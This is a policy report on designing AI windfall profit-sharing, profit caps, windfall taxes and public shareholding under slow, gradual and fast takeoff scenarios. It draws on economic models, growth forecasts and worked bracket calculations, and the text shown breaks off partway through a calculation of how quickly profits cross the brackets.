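# Designing AI windfall profit-sharing and profit caps for slow, gradual and fast takeoff

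## What windfall sharing, profit caps and takeoff speed mean

Windfall sharing refers to policies that would spread very large profits from artificial intelligence (AI) beyond the shareholders of the companies that earn them. A windfall here is a profit so large that a company could earn it only through a transformative advance in AI. A common threshold is 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Even the world's most profitable company falls several hundred billion dollars short of that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology.

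Whoever writes a rule for such profits has to do so before the profits exist and without knowing how fast the economy will change. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect major changes in the US economy but call their nature, timing and size highly uncertain. If AI makes thousands of firms slightly richer over thirty years, a charge that starts when one company's profits reach 1% of gross world product (GWP) collects nothing. If one company becomes dominant between two elections, a legislature that waits for the profits to appear may tax them too late.

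### Four instruments

A Windfall Clause is a binding promise by an AI company to donate a set part of any future windfall. The money goes to what *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) calls a distributor, an organisation that passes the donations on for the public good. The distributor is also the other party to the contract, so it can sue if the company doesn't pay. A company is free not to sign, but if it does, contract law holds it to a formula, the windfall function, which turns its profit as a share of gross world product (GWP) into the amount it owes. *The Windfall Clause* proposes that the company pay small amounts well before its profits reach windfall size, partly because a court could later treat those payments as evidence that the company considered the promise binding.

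A windfall tax is a compulsory levy on profits above a level that the law defines as normal, so it applies whether or not the company agrees to it. The company pays the government, which can use its ordinary powers to assess and collect the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might achieve better compliance than a contract, and that measures from democratic institutions often have more legitimacy. One of their main reservations is that a national government spends mostly on its own citizens, while a Windfall Clause could pay out worldwide. A legislature can also repeal the tax, so the tax binds the company more tightly than it binds the government.

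A profit cap limits what investors or a company may keep and sends the excess elsewhere. OpenAI's "capped-profit" company, as O'Keefe and colleagues described it in 2020, limited first-round investors to 100 times their initial investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Investors bear the cost by forgoing returns above the cap. The company's founding documents or investment agreements name the recipient of the excess and make the cap binding. This is a weakness, because the people who signed those documents can often agree to change them. A legislature could instead impose a cap by statute. Because OpenAI's limit was a multiple of the investment and not a share of gross world product, a cap of that kind can take effect long before any windfall.

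Under public shareholding, a government or a public wealth fund (a publicly owned investment fund that holds assets for citizens and pays out part of their value or income) holds shares in AI companies. It gains when the companies pay dividends or when it sells shares at a profit. If the state buys the shares, taxpayers bear the cost. If it takes them through an equity levy, a tax that a company pays in its own shares, existing shareholders bear the cost because the new shares dilute theirs. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes a levy of this type, with a public trust holding the shares, and US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one in a bill. After the transfer, company law protects the fund's claim as it protects any other shareholder's. The usual model is Norway's oil fund, which invests in thousands of companies and is worth well over $2 trillion, according to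 Prospect. Public ownership does not by itself distribute money to anyone. Fortune (2026) pointed out that income from the US government's current shareholdings returns to the government with no specific use laid down for it.

### Where the Windfall Clause came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to shareholders as usual, and only profits above it would go to humanity at large. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling.

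For some years nobody developed the idea further. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe recalled that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but had not pursued it because they were unsure whether directors, who owe a duty to their shareholders, could legally promise away future profits. O'Keefe came to the institute as an intern in the summer of 2018 and examined that question. *The Windfall Clause*, a short paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), said that the promise should be in effect before any individual company has a serious prospect of such profits. The full report of the same name followed in 2020.

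O'Keefe and colleagues call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and design the Windfall Clause for a small set of low-probability cases in which profits are extreme. Much of their argument rests on that low probability. It keeps the expected cost of signing small, which is why a company might agree and why a court might accept the agreement as a reasonable business decision. They also recognize that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would find the Clause more costly and be less likely to sign. The Clause therefore depends on takeoff speed. There has to be a period when companies take the prospect of extreme profits seriously enough to sign, but not so seriously that they refuse.

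### Three meanings of "slow" and "fast"

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effect grows from modest to transformative, and writers have measured its speed in incompatible ways. Bostrom measures from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when a machine becomes radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. None of these measures refers to the economy, and his fast takeoff would be over before any company had closed its quarterly accounts.

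In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic output instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier one. The test measures how gradually growth accelerates, not how fast it eventually becomes, so even a "slow" takeoff ends with the world economy doubling in a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same ratio to historical estimates of gross world product and found that the Industrial Revolution was not fast by this measure. Only two periods look fast: 4000 to 3000 BC and, less certainly, 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

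Neither scale is much use to someone drafting a tax or a contract, because even a decade of doubled growth would be an upheaval for them. From here on, this report defines the three speeds by their economic effects, with much lower thresholds. Slow takeoff means that AI raises output over decades while growth stays within its historical range. Gradual takeoff means that growth rises to about twice its normal rate and profits shift over roughly five to ten years. Fast takeoff means that growth reaches 15% a year or more, or that the largest profits change hands within about two years. The growth rates for gradual and fast takeoff follow two scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, summarised in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model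 behind them and labels its scenarios modest, substantial and extreme.

This usage differs widely from Christiano's. An economy growing 15% a year counts as fast here, but it would take about five years to double. The slower of Christiano's two doublings takes four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, and if growth kept rising gradually, he would call the whole episode slow. The clause about profits covers cases that output growth could miss. If one company captured most of the software industry's earnings in eighteen months, national output might hardly change, but a profit-sharing rule would face its hardest test.

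### Capable AI and a changed economy

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is the improvement of AI systems as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the growth of their effect on the world, which here means output and profits.

AI capabilities can take off without economic output doing the same. If a construction company's AI learned within a year to do all the design, planning and paperwork for a house, the company still couldn't build many more houses, because building crews, timber and land would be as scarce as before. Davidson uses house-building to make a similar point, and in his growth model even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold unless physical capital or technology also improves. Regulation and slow adoption can hold the economy back too. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's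 economic studies of transformative AI, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things but that nobody uses will have no economic impact.

The economy can also catch up abruptly, even when the technology advances at a steady pace. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a toy example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the calculation is as follows.

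| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

In the four years before the final doubling, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling, so Christiano's test classifies the takeoff as fast even though the technology's pace never changed. A finance ministry that watched only the growth statistics would have seen one unusual year, with 7% growth, before growth reached 20%. The model leaves out the bottlenecks of real economies, so these numbers are not a forecast, but they show how little warning output figures may give.

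Davidson himself warns that economic measures lag behind capabilities, and Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using output as a proxy for takeoff speed. The objection is weaker for profit-sharing than for AI safety, because a profit-sharing rule is a levy on money rather than on capability. It does count against any trigger that is met only once growth figures rise, where a trigger is a measured condition, written down in advance, that brings a policy into force without a new decision.

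### What speed changes for a designer

The most obvious difference is warning time. Under slow takeoff, a legislature can watch profits build up for years and correct a badly chosen threshold. By the reasoning in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond and fewer people paying attention. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company's profits were unlikely to jump quickly from the level at which it owes nothing to a windfall, and they relied on the years in between for practice with small payments. If the largest profits change hands within two years, there may be only one such payment, or none.

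In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI makes 2030 GDP 1.6% larger than it would otherwise be, and in its extreme scenario 32% larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The gains available to share therefore differ twentyfold. An instrument that charges only windfalls may never collect anything in the modest scenario. In the extreme one, ordinary tax receipts would probably rise too, and Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR that governments would then have options "unimaginable today".

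Speed also affects who earns the money. Davidson expects fast progress to give AI less time to spread around the world, leaving fewer important actors. Promises from a handful of developers could then cover most of the windfall. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to copy and customers time to bargain, so the gains may end up with banks, drug makers or shoppers, who have not promised to share them. O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that AI tends towards a natural oligopoly, but say it might instead produce a separate monopoly in each industry if skills learned in one field do not carry over to another. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, could then rise a good deal without any one company earning a windfall.

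Takeoff speed may also affect the balance of power between the company that pays and the government that collects. In a slow takeoff, a government can usually outlast any taxpayer, and it can amend the law every year. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a company with a windfall would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world", with the means to defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. They expect the company to use the same resources to lobby against a tax introduced only after the windfall. In a fast takeoff, the advantage could shift to the company after a rule is drafted but before the first payment. Public shares would not obviously shift it back. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's dependence on the oil companies it partly owns has inhibited its government from acting on climate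 change.

How soon people need the money depends mostly on jobs. Axios reports that unemployment in 2030 hardly changes in the modest scenario, but is 4.6% in the substantial one and nearly 12% in the extreme one. In a slow takeoff, a public fund could reinvest its income for decades before paying anyone. In a fast one, people who lose their jobs need an income within months, while the companies may be putting all their earnings into new data centres and paying no dividends. The first payments from a tax on the previous year's profits, or from a fund that relies on dividends, could easily arrive well after the layoffs.

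## Choosing the growth assumptions

A windfall rule depends on four quantities that nobody yet knows: how fast output will grow, what share of it owners of capital will receive, how much of that share one company could earn, and how many years will pass between the first clear signs and the largest profits. People seldom state their opinions about AI in these terms. Someone who is sure that AI will do most office work by 2028 may still have no idea what a chip maker will earn in 2031.

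There is no consensus forecast either, so designers have to choose a growth assumption without one. In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. People in the AI industry tend towards the high end and economists towards the low end. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

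### From tasks to output

The model that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic is a good place to start, because its inputs are things that people who follow AI already have views on. It divides US work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and counts each performance of a task separately, so AI can do some contract reviews while people do the rest. Five inputs do most of the work:

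- the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect
- how often people actually use it for those tasks
- the productivity gain each time
- how often AI does the task alone instead of helping a worker
- how many new human tasks appear for every task that AI takes over

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it in a tenth of those cases, or 1.4% of the economy's work. The scenarios then diverge as shown below. Dollar figures are in 2025 prices and come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Capital income is calculated as GDP times the capital share.

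| Start of 2030, United States | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI where it could help | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Cases in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
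| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Capital share | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Capital income | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it in 40% of cases, so it plays a part in 12% of all work. Productivity on that work rises by the 57% shown in the table, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45, and then by the 60% of national income that labour earns, gives a rise of about 3% in what the country can produce with the same workers and machines. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, mainly because automation makes investment more attractive and the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger.

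Without AI, GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion and capital income about $13.4 trillion. AI therefore adds about $0.4 trillion to capital income in the modest scenario, $2.5 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one. Labour income stays near $20 trillion in all three, so in the extreme scenario nearly all of the GDP gain goes to owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but their survey of 10,980 US adults gives some idea of what the public expects. When the typical respondent's answers are run through the model, GDP in 2030 is 8.6% above its no-AI level, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

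### From capital income to one company's profit

The $24.3 trillion of capital income is the yearly rental value of all the country's capital, from office blocks to data centres, so not all of it is profit that a windfall rule could share out. In the extreme scenario, replacing capital that wears out takes about $9 trillion of it, at the model's depreciation rate of 5% a year. That leaves about $15 trillion, compared with $7.6 trillion without AI, and landlords and pension funds have a claim on it as well as shareholders in AI companies.

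The model also contains no AI windfall. Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, in which firms sell at cost and capital earns only its market return. This simplification is standard, but Anthropic would be among the companies paying under most windfall rules, and its model leaves out developers' profits. A designer therefore has to get the third quantity, concentration, from another source.

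The model can at least show how concentrated the gains from AI would have to be for a company to reach a threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP). If the rest of the world produces a round $100 trillion in 2030, that threshold is between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion in all three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds only about $0.3 trillion to US capital income after replacement costs, so a company that captured all of it would still earn too little from AI to reach the threshold. A company would need about 80% of the gain in the substantial scenario and about 20% in the extreme scenario. Existing profits and foreign sales would lower these shares. Even so, a rule that starts at 1% of GWP would be nearly irrelevant in the modest scenario, would require a near-monopoly in the substantial one, and could plausibly apply to one or two companies in the extreme one.

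The $100 trillion figure matters because the model covers only the United States. If AI raised output elsewhere by the same 32% as in the extreme scenario, GWP would be about $177 trillion instead of $144 trillion, and the threshold would rise from $1.44 trillion to $1.77 trillion. A US developer with the same profit could therefore owe money if other countries adopt AI slowly but nothing if they adopt it quickly. Anyone who sets a threshold in GWP needs a separate assumption about AI adoption abroad.

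The results also depend on how readily investors supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about this. GDP ends up 21% above its no-AI level if supply is sluggish, and 43% above if supply is unlimited at the normal return. Capital income is about $24 trillion in both cases. But the average wage is 9% below its no-AI level with sluggish supply and 30% above it with unlimited supply. A designer who misjudges investment may therefore still estimate capital income about right, but badly misjudge how many people will need the money.

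Outside economists read a draft of the model, and Anthropic lists the objections it has not yet answered. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. If they grow instead, the capital share should rise by less than the table suggests. Reviewers also wanted the model to state more clearly that it ignores the extra demand from building data centres. This omission matters here because some of the first large AI profits may come from that construction. The model also leaves out highly capable robots and policy responses. Some reviewers thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, which is the central issue in the dispute over explosive growth.

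### Slow growth with a high capital share

Dynan and colleagues look thirty years ahead instead of four, and ask how AI would affect the US federal budget if Congress left current policy unchanged. Their four scenarios build on Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Productivity below means total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

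| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Reduction in federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 0.5 points | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 39% of GDP |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | 16% | Richest fifth, as wages and capital income | None | 49% of GDP |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | 16% | Richest fifth, as wages and capital income | 2% | About 49% of GDP |
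| Capital wins | 1 point | 35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | 49% of GDP |

All four are slow takeoffs in the sense used here. When capital wins, GDP is 35% higher after thirty years, about the same gain as Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches in less than four. If capital starts with 40% of national income and receives all of that 35% increase, its share rises to about 56%, slightly above the 54.8% in the extreme scenario. Dynan and colleagues mention that some analysts, such as Trammell and Patel, expect capital's share to go higher still. Growth and the capital share are therefore separate assumptions, and a designer who expects slow takeoff can't conclude that capital's share will stay near 40%.

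The capital-wins scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the more-inequality scenario but reduces federal debt by the same amount, because the extra income is taxed at little more than half the rate. In the more-inequality scenario, the richest fifth of households receive the extra income as a mix of wages and capital income, and Dynan and colleagues apply those households' average federal tax rate of 25.9%. In the capital-wins scenario, all of it goes to capital. They assume that half is an ordinary return on new investment, on which federal taxes take about 10%, and that half comes from existing assets and above-normal profits, on which corporate and capital gains taxes together take about 28%. They cut the resulting average of 19% to 15% to allow for evasion. If wages had shared in the gain, the reduction in debt would have been 94% of GDP.

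Of the 39% in the rising-tide scenario, about 30 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from extra revenue relative to GDP. Retirees' benefits, for example, rise with prices once they have retired, so they fall behind other people's incomes. But Congress has tended to keep most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, and Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may prove partly illusory. Growth alone is thus a poor substitute for a rule about sharing profits. For the case where capital takes all the gains, they consider public ownership of businesses among other responses.

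### Will growth explode?

Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, a jump on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI could cause it mainly by removing the limit that labour places on growth. A country can double its machines but not its workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can expand the workforce too. Doubling all inputs then at least doubles output, and some of that output can be reinvested to double them again. They add that the AI workforce could expand very quickly and that automating many tasks in a short period would itself cause a burst of output.

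Research is another, more disputed source of acceleration. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would bring the change sooner but might not be enough to cause it. AI research is a special case because each improvement in AI also improves the AI doing the research. Korinek warns in Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

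His own model for Anthropic cannot produce one. AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research in this model, so a GDP gain of 5% raises the growth rate of new ideas by at most 5%, for example from 1% a year to 1.05%. By 2030, even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say these effects are probably a lower bound. Gains from AI improving itself enter the model only through the productivity figures the user types in, so a user who expects such gains has to raise those figures.

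Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now believe more strongly in a fast takeoff than they did in the summer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI's help alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now think that if nobody deliberately slows development by much, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They give a 35–65% chance that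 AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their record calls for caution but not dismissal. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, AI 2027, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of that scenario. The new forecast relies most on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Others have moved in the same direction. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff allowed for years of visible acceleration, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics.

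The better arguments against explosive growth are compatible with all of this. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already under way but still consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4–5% as a much more reasonable baseline and note that even this would be massive. It is about twice the normal US rate, so two of the firmest critics of explosive growth expect gradual rather than slow takeoff.

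Other sceptics often appeal to weak links, the slow steps that delay all the rest, as building crews do in the house-building example. Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic model, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. He thinks growth may well accelerate eventually, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on his essay. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have estimated the delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises their result as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

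Slow adoption also limits growth. Korinek and colleagues cite survey results from late 2025 in which 18% of US firms used AI, most of them for only a few tasks. If adoption stays slow, the AI Futures Project's forecast and a cautious growth forecast can both be right. For example, if AI could do all the cognitive work in the economy by 2030, about 62% of all tasks, but firms used it in only a fifth of the cases where they could, it would take part in about 12% of the economy's work, the same share as in the substantial scenario. This shows how much of the result depends on AI's customers rather than the laboratories, although the gain on each task might well be larger than in that scenario, and so might the share of work that AI does alone.

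Physical limits are harder to overcome through persuasion or competition. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work end up 34% above their no-AI level, because the economy still needs more electricians and builders than it has. The model leaves out capable robots, which would loosen this limit.

Bottlenecks of this kind put a clearer limit on how far output can rise than on how fast it gets there. In Tom Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP about fourfold. Growth would average about 15% a year if the economy reached that ceiling in ten years, which is fast takeoff, but 3.5% if it took forty. The research group Epoch AI extended its own growth model to include investor uncertainty and obstacles to moving workers between jobs, and still came to think explosive growth possible in a wider range of cases than before. In *AI and explosive growth redux*,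 it acknowledges that no single model will capture every bottleneck, but also asks whether sceptics who keep adding bottlenecks are forcing the model towards the answer they want.

The most defensible central case for a windfall rule written now combines fast progress in capabilities with gradual growth in output. There is strong, recent evidence for rapid capability gains, but much weaker evidence that firms will reorganise and build as quickly, and most of the effect on GDP by 2030 depends on whether they do. Fast takeoff is still too plausible to leave out, particularly because the largest profits could change hands within two years without any surge in output.

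### Who keeps the profit

Dynan and colleagues quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who expects much of AI's value to go to the companies that "build and deploy" it and to their investors. That could include almost any company, since even a law firm that uses AI deploys it.

Falling prices are the main reason to doubt that developers will keep most of the money. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

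Suppose a bank that used to spend $300 million a year on checking contracts now pays an AI developer $130 million for the same work. If the price of that capability falls 13-fold, the bank pays $10 million the following year. The AI still checks as many contracts, so the economy loses nothing, but the developer loses $120 million of revenue and would have to sell 13 times as much of the service to make it up. The bank keeps the saving until a rival cuts its fees. After that, the saving goes to borrowers and isn't recorded as profit. If this happens across the economy, output could grow by 5% or even 15% a year while developers earn thin profits.

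However, the estimate applies to a fixed level of capability, and developers most want to sell their newest models. A company can charge high prices for AI that no rival can match, for as long as its lead lasts. Automated research might lengthen that lead. METR's estimate of doubled progress was specific to Anthropic, and if one company's research speeds up more than its rivals', it could keep replacing its product before the price collapses. Theft could shorten the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. A stolen model would be a disaster for security and would also end the developer's pricing power.

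When demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips and data centres, chip makers and cloud firms can raise prices, even if the developers renting from them earn very little. Korinek and colleagues expect new computing capacity to arrive fairly quickly, since investors worldwide finance it and builders can finish it in a year or two. This should eliminate the extra profit over time in a slow or gradual takeoff, but a shortage of a year or two could last for most of a fast takeoff. A chip designer with no close competitor might profit even more, because other firms can build more data centres but can't easily copy its chips.

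Even in a slow takeoff, when customers probably do best, the gains may not spread to everyone. A customer with its own monopoly, such as a drug maker with a patent on a medicine that AI helped it find, can keep the savings instead of passing them on. A designer who assumes the windfall will go to AI developers should therefore check what the rule would collect if the windfall went to a chip maker or a company that uses AI well.

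### Assumptions for the three speeds

Years of warning are the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, partly because growth figures react late. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists the symptoms of takeoff in order: rapid scientific progress outside AI, a fall in the value of cognitive labour, robots that can build robots, and finally rapid economic growth. His team's three scenarios for the United States look much alike until the end of 2027, and the extreme one reaches 15% growth by January 2030. In that scenario, a government that waited for GDP figures to diverge would have about two years before growth reached 15%. It would have less time to act if a company's profits rose sooner than GDP.

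The growth rates, capital shares and capital incomes in the table below come from the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, except those attributed to Dynan and colleagues. The entries for earners and years of warning are judgements based on the evidence above. The last row gives an exception to the usual pattern for each takeoff speed, and a rule should also work in that case.

| Assumption | Slow takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
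|---|---|---|---|
| US output growth | 2–3% a year | 4–5.5% a year | 15% a year or more, or little change if only profits move fast |
| US capital share | About 41% in 2030 | About 44% in 2030 | About 55% in 2030 |
| US capital income in 2030 | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |
| Share of AI's gains to US capital that one company would need to reach 1% of GWP | More than all of them | About 80% | About 20% |
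| Likely main earners | Customers and firms in many industries | Chip makers and cloud firms early on, then customers as prices fall | A leading developer or chip maker, while its lead or the shortage lasts |
| Warning before the largest profits | Ten years or more | Two to five years | Less than two years, possibly months |
| Awkward case to test | Capital takes all the gains and its share reaches about 56% after 30 years, as when capital wins in Dynan and colleagues | One developer keeps its lead and earns most of the gains | Output grows 15% a year but competition leaves no company with a windfall |

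## Setting the profit threshold and the rate

After settling on growth assumptions, a designer has to choose how much profit a company must make before it owes anything and what share of further profit it then pays. The best-known example is the windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. They offered it as an illustration and thought the ideal version might look very different.

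### The 2020 example

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall function to meet six criteria:

- transparency: outsiders can easily check what a company owes and whether it has paid
- scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy at the time
- adequacy: the payments are in proportion to the problems they are meant to address
- pre-windfall commitment: the company pays small sums as it approaches a windfall
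- incentive alignment: the company always gains by earning more
- competitiveness: companies that sign can keep up with rivals that don't

Some of these criteria conflict. Adequacy requires high rates, but competitiveness requires low ones, and a formula that allows for every complication is not easy to check.

Their example works like an income tax with four brackets. The dollar figures below are based on a 2026 gross world product (GWP) of $128 trillion, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast cited in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

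| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in 2026 dollars | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

Each rate is marginal, so it applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company whose profit equals 2% of GWP would owe nothing on profit equal to the first 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% on the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of GWP, and 20% on the last 1%, which is 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profit. In 2026 dollars, it would earn $2.56 trillion and owe $268 billion.

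The average rate rises much more slowly than the marginal rate. A company pays 0.9% of its whole profit when that profit reaches 1% of GWP, 16% when it reaches 5%, and 18% when it reaches 10%. The amount owed also doesn't jump at any threshold. A company that earns $1 billion beyond the 1% line owes $200 million more, so it has no reason to keep its profit just below the line.

O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that companies would recognise. A typical Fortune 500 company gives away about 1% of its profit, and 20% is slightly below the US corporate tax rate. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they put gross world product at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), and would owe $488 billion.

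### Where today's companies fall

When O'Keefe and colleagues applied the brackets to 2018 profits, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reached the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of GWP and would have owed nothing.

AI has since lifted NVIDIA, which designs the chips in many AI data centres, over the first threshold. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, reports a profit before tax of $141.5 billion for the year to January 2026. That is 0.12% of world output in 2025, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118.2 trillion. If NVIDIA had signed the Windfall Clause with this function, it would have owed about $230 million. A year earlier it earned $84 billion, or 0.075% of world output, and would have owed nothing.

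NVIDIA's profits have kept rising. Net income was $43 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $58.3 billion in the next, according to ICTbusiness' *NVIDIA Breaks More Records in Fiscal Q1*. NVIDIA then reported $59.7 billion and $65.3 billion for the following two quarters. These figures are after tax, but the example function uses pre-tax profit. Adding tax back at the 16–18% rate NVIDIA expects for the year gives roughly $270 billion over the four quarters, or 0.21% of GWP. NVIDIA would owe about $1.4 billion, or half a percent of that profit.

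Alphabet, Apple or Saudi Aramco would also owe something for any year it earned more than about $128 billion before tax. That threshold has risen from $87 billion in 2018 because gross world product in current dollars has grown by nearly half since then.

Even NVIDIA is still far from a windfall. Its profit would have to grow almost fivefold to reach 1% of GWP, or $1.28 trillion. In the quarter to October, its operating income was 67% of revenue. At that margin, its customers would have to spend about $1.9 trillion a year for NVIDIA to earn that much. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that NVIDIA forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, which is $520 billion a year at that rate.

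A contract also has to specify which measure of profit it uses, because a company free to choose after signing would presumably choose the lowest. For the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA published net income of $58.3 billion under standard US accounting rules, 28% more than its adjusted figure of $45.5 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out, among other things, gains on shares that NVIDIA owns in other companies.

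### How quickly profits could cross the brackets

The 1% bracket gives a company years of practice only if O'Keefe and colleagues were right that profits were unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. That depends on how fast profit and GWP grow. If profit grows at a yearly rate g and GWP at a yearly rate w, the company's profit as a share of GWP is multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + w) each year. Growing from 0.1% to 1% of GWP then takes log(10) / log((1 + g)/(1 + w)) years.

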